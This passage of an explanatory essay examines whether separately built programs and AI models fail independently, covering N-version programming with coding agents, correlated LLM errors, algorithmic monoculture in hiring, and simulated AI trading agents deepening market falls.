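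The most common mistake concerned the smallest circle that can contain three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, this circle passes through only two of them. Many agents calculated the larger circle that passes through all three, so their programs could conclude that the points did not fit when they did. This was an error in geometry, although Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. Their explanation is plausible for some rarer failures, which came from an ambiguity about how to compare angles.

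Changing the language or the coding tool did little to prevent shared failures. In 210 pairs of versions, both versions failed at least once, and in 121 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions all failing on the same 419 inputs. Those inputs would then have a θ of 18/48, or 0.375, and by the voting formula a group of three should get them wrong about 31% of the time. In the experiment, 31.5% of the groups failed at least once, and no group failed more than 419 times.

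Voting therefore did little about the shared mistake, which affected 37.5% of single versions and about 31% of groups. It cut average failures from 387 to 131, but mostly by outvoting one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single versions would have averaged about 173 failures. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results are good evidence that voting protects against an unusually bad version, but much weaker evidence that it protects against a misunderstanding that many versions share.

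More testing of a single version might have done better. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has a 95% chance of showing up in about 7,200 random tests, if the developer can check the answers. A second version partly provides that check. The developer runs both versions on the same inputs, investigates every disagreement, and then needs to deploy only one. With two versions picked at random from the 48, this method would miss the circle error only if both contained it, which has a 14% chance. Bishop reports that such comparisons found 31 of the 33 known faults in the reactor programs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses similar mathematics to show that repeating one fault-finding method brings diminishing returns, while a different method may find what the first one missed.

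Tests on other tasks also show failures that are far from independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures coincided most on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, where ordinary use is least likely to expose a fault before it matters.

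Littlewood and Miller's reasoning implies that a larger change of method should help more. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) paired programs by 14 models with programs people wrote before such models were in common use. It found that combining versions can improve reliability, especially when they come from different sources, but that the gain depends on the task, the language and the model's settings. The two sources aren't fully separate, since the models learned from human code.

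### Voting and dividing deployments

Each deployment in the hospital example runs only one version, and different hospitals have different versions, whereas every deployment in a voting system runs all the versions. Suppose again that there are 1,000 deployments and that each version has a 1% chance of failing everywhere in a given period. In the correlated case, 2% of periods bring an event that each version mishandles half the time, independently of the others, so the correlation between the versions' failures is about 0.5.

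| Arrangement | Expected failures, independent versions | Chance that all fail, independent versions | Expected failures, correlated versions | Chance that all fail, correlated versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version everywhere | 10 | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| Three versions, a third of deployments each | 10 | 1 in a million | 10 | 0.25% |
| Three versions voting in every deployment | 0.3 | 0.03% | 10 | 1% |

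Dividing the deployments among separately written programs only makes a total failure less likely. Running three programs in each deployment and taking a majority vote can also greatly reduce the expected number of failures. When the vote fails, though, it fails in every deployment, because they all run the same three programs. Every deployment also shares any fault in the code that counts the votes. If the programs fail together, voting achieves nothing, yet each deployment still has to run all three.

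The experiments measure whether versions fail on the same input, which is what matters when versions vote on an output. When different deployments run different versions, it matters most if one trigger reaches them all, such as the date 29 February or an attack that works on several versions. If hospitals receive unrelated inputs, two versions with the same fault will usually fail on different days, as two copies of one program would.

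### The cost of correlated versions

The hospital example can now include a correlation ρ between the failures of any two versions. D is again the number of versions, C the design cost of each, and k the coefficient of the squared term in the loss. The variance of the number of failed deployments grows by the design effect, this time applied to versions:

total cost = CD + Np + k(Np)² + kN²p(1 − p) · [1 + (D − 1)ρ]/D.

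With N = 1,000, p = 0.01, k = 0.01 and C = 10, this is 10D + 11 + 99[1 + (D − 1)ρ]/D.

| Versions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 105.25 | 125.05 |
| 3 | 74 | 83.9 | 107 | 133.4 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 86.9 | 112.9 | 142.6 |

With a correlation of 0.5, two versions are cheapest. They save 14.75 units compared with one version, about a third of the 46 units that three independent versions would save. A second version is worth its design cost if the correlation is below about 0.8.

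In the missile experiments, the correlation averaged over all pairs was about 0.02 for the students' programs and roughly 0.15 for the coding agents', both well below 0.5. At 0.15, three versions would still be the best choice and would keep most of the saving. But these averages come from random inputs to one small program, and a hospital network that buys two versions gets one particular pair, which might never fail together or might contain the same mistake about circles.

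Cheaper programming offsets some of the effect of correlation. If each version cost 1 unit instead of 10, seven versions would minimize the total cost at a correlation of 0.5. That total would be 74.6, almost the same as the total for three independent versions at the original price. However cheap the versions become, the total cannot fall below 60.5, because half the variance comes from failures that the versions share.

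This limit matters more in a larger population. With 10,000 deployments and the same number of technicians, one version would cost 10,110 units in total, while 31 independent versions would cost about 830. At a correlation of 0.5, even the best choice, 22 versions, would cost about 5,600.

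## Whether different machine-learning models fail separately

In the missile experiments, a person or a coding agent wrote the rules of every program, but nobody writes out the rules of a machine-learning model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Two models can therefore make the same mistakes because they learned from similar examples, even if the companies that trained them shared no code.

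### Three degrees of sharing

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled it mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Organizations can share a whole model or only part of what went into it.

A thousand hospitals that run the same trained model are running identical copies. Hospitals can also start from one large general-purpose model, called a base model, and train it further on their own records. This changes some of its behavior, but a gap in what the base model learned may remain in every adapted version. Models bought from unrelated companies have the least in common, although those companies may have trained them on largely the same books and web pages.

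*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how a shared base model might affect the capital needed to cover losses at the 99% level. A financial firm that runs a single AI agent needs $2,245. The figure falls to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 with 256 agents on one base model, about five times as much. If the 256 agents always failed together, it would stay at $2,245, so the calculation treats agents on one base model as strongly but not perfectly correlated. The similarity of real models has to be measured.

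### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. For each pair, it measured how often both models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
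| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figure is higher on HELM because its questions have three wrong answers each, while most of those on Hugging Face have nine.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. But some models with no publicly known connection made nearly identical mistakes. One from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

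These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models fail together. If two hospitals use different models and both models give a wrong dose, both patients are at risk whether or not the doses match. Matching matters when one model checks another. Suppose a hospital runs two models and sends every disagreement to a pharmacist. Of 1,000 cases that both models get wrong, the pharmacist would see about 667 if the models' answers matched a third of the time, and 400 if they matched 60% of the time.

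Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others and found that it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. As a result, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for models sharing a company or architecture. The study's models are all older and weaker than the best ones at the end of 2026. If the pattern has continued, current models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike.

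Joint failures can become rarer even as models' failures become more correlated. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 20% of cases and both wrong on 10%, while two newer ones are each wrong on 5% and both wrong on 4%. The correlation rises from about 0.38 to 0.79, but joint failures fall by more than half. A second model is less useful as a safeguard in the newer pair, because it fails in four out of five cases where the first one does, compared with half in the older pair. A hospital would still be safer with either of the newer models.

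### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

The chance figures assume that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong answers, but exam writers usually include one that looks right. If 70% of the models that answer a question wrongly pick one of three wrong answers and 15% pick each of the others, two of these models choosing independently will pick the same answer 53.5% of the time, not far below the 60% on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

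*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 language models all failed on the same 160 questions of a 12,000-question exam. If the models had failed independently, all 37 would have missed only about three of the same questions, even if each model got 80% of the exam wrong. On one of the 160, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the test itself, since the paper found that flaws in the test sometimes caused models to agree.

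Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports one of the highest correlations, an average of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise. But each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so the shared outcome makes the errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two people independently picked a random number between 0 and 1 for each event, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

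Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much such results depend on the definition of independence. A simple baseline uses only the accuracies of the two models, p₁ and p₂. Independent models should then both be right or both be wrong on a share

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the questions. This ignores the fact that some questions are harder than others, which also makes separately written programs fail together. Jo and colleagues therefore added difficulty, using a method from exam design called item response theory. In their version,

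chance that model j is right on question i = Φ(sᵢAⱼ + eᵢ).

Here Aⱼ is the model's ability, eᵢ is how easy the question is, and sᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these quantities from the models' answers and counted only the remaining correlation as monoculture. On HELM, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. More of it remained on Hugging Face.

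The models on HELM may really be independent once question difficulty is taken into account, or they may all share a blind spot, which the method would count as difficulty. To test this, Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no leftover correlation, although models from one company probably have a lot in common. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that had seemed hard. They got the same result with models that predict people's incomes, where forty random forests looked unrelated until they added other types of model.

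A shared blind spot is therefore hardest to detect when every available model has it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of joint failures as independent. They advise researchers to justify their baseline and their choice of models and questions, to try several reasonable baselines, and to investigate any differences in the results. When they did this, they could not determine whether there was real monoculture on HELM. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in different subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real monoculture.

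In a hospital network, the number of hospitals that fail does not depend on why their models agree. Suppose 20% of cases are hard, and each of two models independently gets half of the hard cases wrong and none of the others. Each model is wrong on 10% of cases, and the raw correlation between their errors is 0.44. Both are wrong on 5% of cases, even though the correlation is zero after adjusting for difficulty. The adjusted correlation is more useful for choosing a remedy. If a case is hard for every model on the market, changing supplier will not help, and the network needs a doctor to review it. If the models fail because they came from one family, a model from another family may get the case right.

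Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four wordings of the instructions. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Even changing the wording made one model's predictions somewhat more varied.

Rejection by all 50 models is a very strict standard. If each model independently had a 90% chance of rejecting an applicant, all 50 would reject that applicant only about 0.5% of the time, while a given pair would do so 81% of the time. Most organizations will run fewer than 50 models, so how often two or three fail together matters more to them.

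### Why firms choose the shared model

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that firms can each gain from using a shared ranking and still lose as a group. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate shared one. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two mediocre. These numbers are illustrative:

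| Place of the excellent candidate | Private ranking | Shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 55% |
| Second | 25% | 25% |
| Third | 25% | 20% |

If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire its top two candidates, so the excellent candidate gets a job 80% of the time. With private rankings, the firm that chooses first hires the excellent candidate 50% of the time. If it doesn't, the second firm will do so if its own ranking puts that candidate first, or puts them second and the first firm has already hired the candidate above. The probability of this is 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%. The excellent candidate therefore gets a job 50% + 50% × 62.5% = 81.25% of the time.

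The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate, averaged over who chooses first.

| Rankings in use | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both private | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| A shared, B private | 44.4% | 39.1% |
| Both shared | 40% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then end up slightly worse off than they were with private rankings.

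Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of private accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either must be better on average than that ranking's runner-up. A firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm that chooses first used a less accurate ranking.

The loss in the example is small, and it disappears if the shared ranking is much better than the private ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight limit on the loss in this kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

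The firms in this result lose because the second firm no longer adds any information, which happens even on an ordinary day with an algorithm that works as designed. For hospitals or vehicles, the result mainly helps explain how a shared model can spread. Each buyer gets the more accurate model, while others bear part of the harm from everyone having it.

### What the hiring debate says about failure

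Much of the research on algorithmic monoculture concerns who gets a job. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm excludes no more people than separate algorithms would, as in Hedden and Raghavan's three-candidate example. It can exclude more if each employer accepts everyone above a certain rank.

Kim and colleagues simulated firms using language models to rank job applicants. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. The 20% figure is roughly what five or six independent rankings would produce, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, 30 firms had one job each for 60 applicants, so half the applicants had to go without.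 When all the firms shared a single model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because an applicant ranked highly by one firm was ranked highly by all and could choose among them.

In a smaller version with 15 firms, the firms did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies, even though these models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A hospital network could likewise do worse by buying a poor model just because it is different.

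Hedden and Raghavan also reply to the worry that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year. They argue that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. These arguments are about fairness, and a hospital network cannot use them to estimate how likely it is to lose all its dosing systems at once, because a wrong dose at one hospital does not lead to a right dose at another.

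A combined algorithm can do better on average than several separate ones, as it did in hiring simulations, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of a total failure. Every firm then depends on the combined algorithm, so a fault in the code that merges the estimates, or in a data source it relies on, can affect them all.

The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling is that it can stop everyone from learning which option is better. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments, and an algorithm always recommends the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment fails its first few patients, the algorithm stops recommending it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Every hospital makes this mistake if they all share one record, but if they keep separate records, some groups of hospitals will probably continue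 with the better treatment.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 choices between two options. The more separate groups there were, the less often the combined evidence pointed to the wrong option. If each of three groups independently had a 10% chance of abandoning the better treatment, all three would do so one time in a thousand. The simulated groups were not fully independent, because they started with the same few results. An algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain options would also help, but patients may not want the treatment that currently looks worse.

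A shared recommendation can also cause problems because everyone acts on it at once. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) considers firms that all interview the same top-scoring candidates. It finds that the overall result can improve greatly if each firm accounts for the others' behavior, even though they all keep the same algorithm.

### Several models from one set of data

A developer with only one dataset can still train several slightly different models on it, because training usually involves some randomness, such as in the starting values of a model's internal numbers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when training several models this way makes it less likely that they all fail on the same case.

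A newly trained model might have a 10% chance of giving the wrong dose to a certain type of patient. If the error depends only on the randomness in training, three models trained on the same dataset will all be wrong 0.1% of the time. If it depends only on which records happened to be in the dataset, all three will be wrong 10% of the time, because one dataset in ten produces the error in every model trained on it.

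Cohen and colleagues use a property called pointwise replicability to tell how much a model's errors depend on the randomness in training. A table for one type of patient could have a row for each possible set of random choices in training and a column for each possible dataset, with each cell recording whether the resulting model is right. Replicability means that models trained with the same random choices on two datasets from the same source give the same answer with probability at least 1 − ρ. If ρ is small, most rows are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so whether a model is right depends much more on the random choices than on the dataset.

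Let q be the chance that a single run gives the wrong answer, and suppose it is below one half. A row that is mostly wrong contributes at least one half to the average error, so no more than 2q of the rows can be mostly wrong. On all but a share √ρ of datasets, at most a further √ρ of the rows depart from their usual answer. The chance that k new runs on such a dataset are all wrong is therefore at most

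(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 5%, ρ = 0.0001 and three runs, this is about 0.13%, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets. But a learning method this replicable may need an enormous amount of data. Cohen and colleagues note that collecting a separate dataset for each model is usually cheaper.

More runs cannot supply information that is missing from the data. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition that calls for a different dose. A dataset of 1,000 random records has about a 37% chance of including no patient with the condition, and then all the models may make the same mistake. With 3,000 records the chance is 5%, and with 7,000 it is 0.09%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid this need for more data.

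Splitting the data among models does not help in this example. If three models each learn from 1,000 of the 3,000 records, all three miss the condition only if it appears nowhere in the 3,000, which still has a 5% chance, and each model alone misses it 37% of the time instead of 5%. Splitting can help with other errors. Cohen and colleagues cite a result showing that two models trained on separate halves of the data have a better worst-case guarantee against joint mistakes than one model trained on all of it. The result assumes that one of the rules the models could learn is always right.

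Models from two suppliers may both miss the same rare condition if they were trained on the same hospitals' records, even if their software differs. A hospital network that wants one model to catch another's errors therefore needs to ask where each model's training data came from.

### When AI agents sell at the same time

AI agents that manage savings could do damage together even if none of them makes a mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated agents that trade 20 large American stocks for many clients. Each agent uses an AI company's model to assess the stocks, and its trades move prices. Half the agents also sell automatically when prices become volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

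Kohli calculated how many independent investors the agents' opinions amount to when there are very many clients:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − u)(c + (1 − c)H)].

Here u is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from a client's own circumstances, c is the share of the rest that is common to all companies' models, and H is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index of market concentration. Kohli set u at 0.4, c at 0.48 and H at 0.66, which gives a result of about 2.0. The value of H comes from worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of the market. If a very large number of tiny companies shared the market instead, the result would rise only to 3.5, because their models would still have much in common.

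Concentration on one company mattered when that company's model went wrong. Kohli gave the agents false bad news for five days and measured how far their selling pushed the market down:

| Agents that received the false news | Fall in the market |
|---|---|
| All agents | 1.22% |
| Customers of a company with 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| Customers of a company with 40% of agents | 0.67% |
| Customers of one of ten equal companies | 0.19% |

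A failure at the dominant company therefore did more than five times as much damage as one at a company with a tenth of the market. But ten companies have more chances to fail. If each is as likely to fail as a single company would be, and they fail at different times, their falls add up to 1.9%, compared with 1.22% for one company that serves everyone. Having more companies makes the worst event smaller, but it reduces the average damage only if one large fall does more harm than several small ones of the same total size.

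Concentration did not matter for market-wide selling on ordinary bad days. Kohli measured the fall due to the agents' own trading that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded, and then tried several remedies:

| Change | Effect on the five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal companies instead of a dominant one | almost none |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
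| Varied settings for the automatic selling rules | 52% smaller |
| Spread-out trades, varied settings and a cap on heavy trading | 63% smaller |

An agent that changes its opinion usually sells one stock to buy another, so shared opinions mostly crowd money into or out of particular stocks. The automatic rules reduce a client's holdings of all stocks, and they do this for many clients at once because they respond to the same price movements. Varying the rules' settings keeps the agents from all acting on the same day while still protecting each client. Adding random noise to the opinions made things worse because it greatly increased trading without spreading out the sales.

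Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents would have deepened the 2020 fall by about 8.6 percentage points, or 2.5 points with the combined remedy. In the slower decline of 2008, they would have made the final fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and bought again before the market reached its lowest point.

These results come from a simulation whose agents follow fixed rules instead of running real language models. The simulation also leaves out traders who might profit by buying when the agents sell, and their buying could soften a fall in prices. If real language models often changed their opinion of the whole market together, rather than their opinions of single stocks, concentration on one company would probably matter more than it did here.
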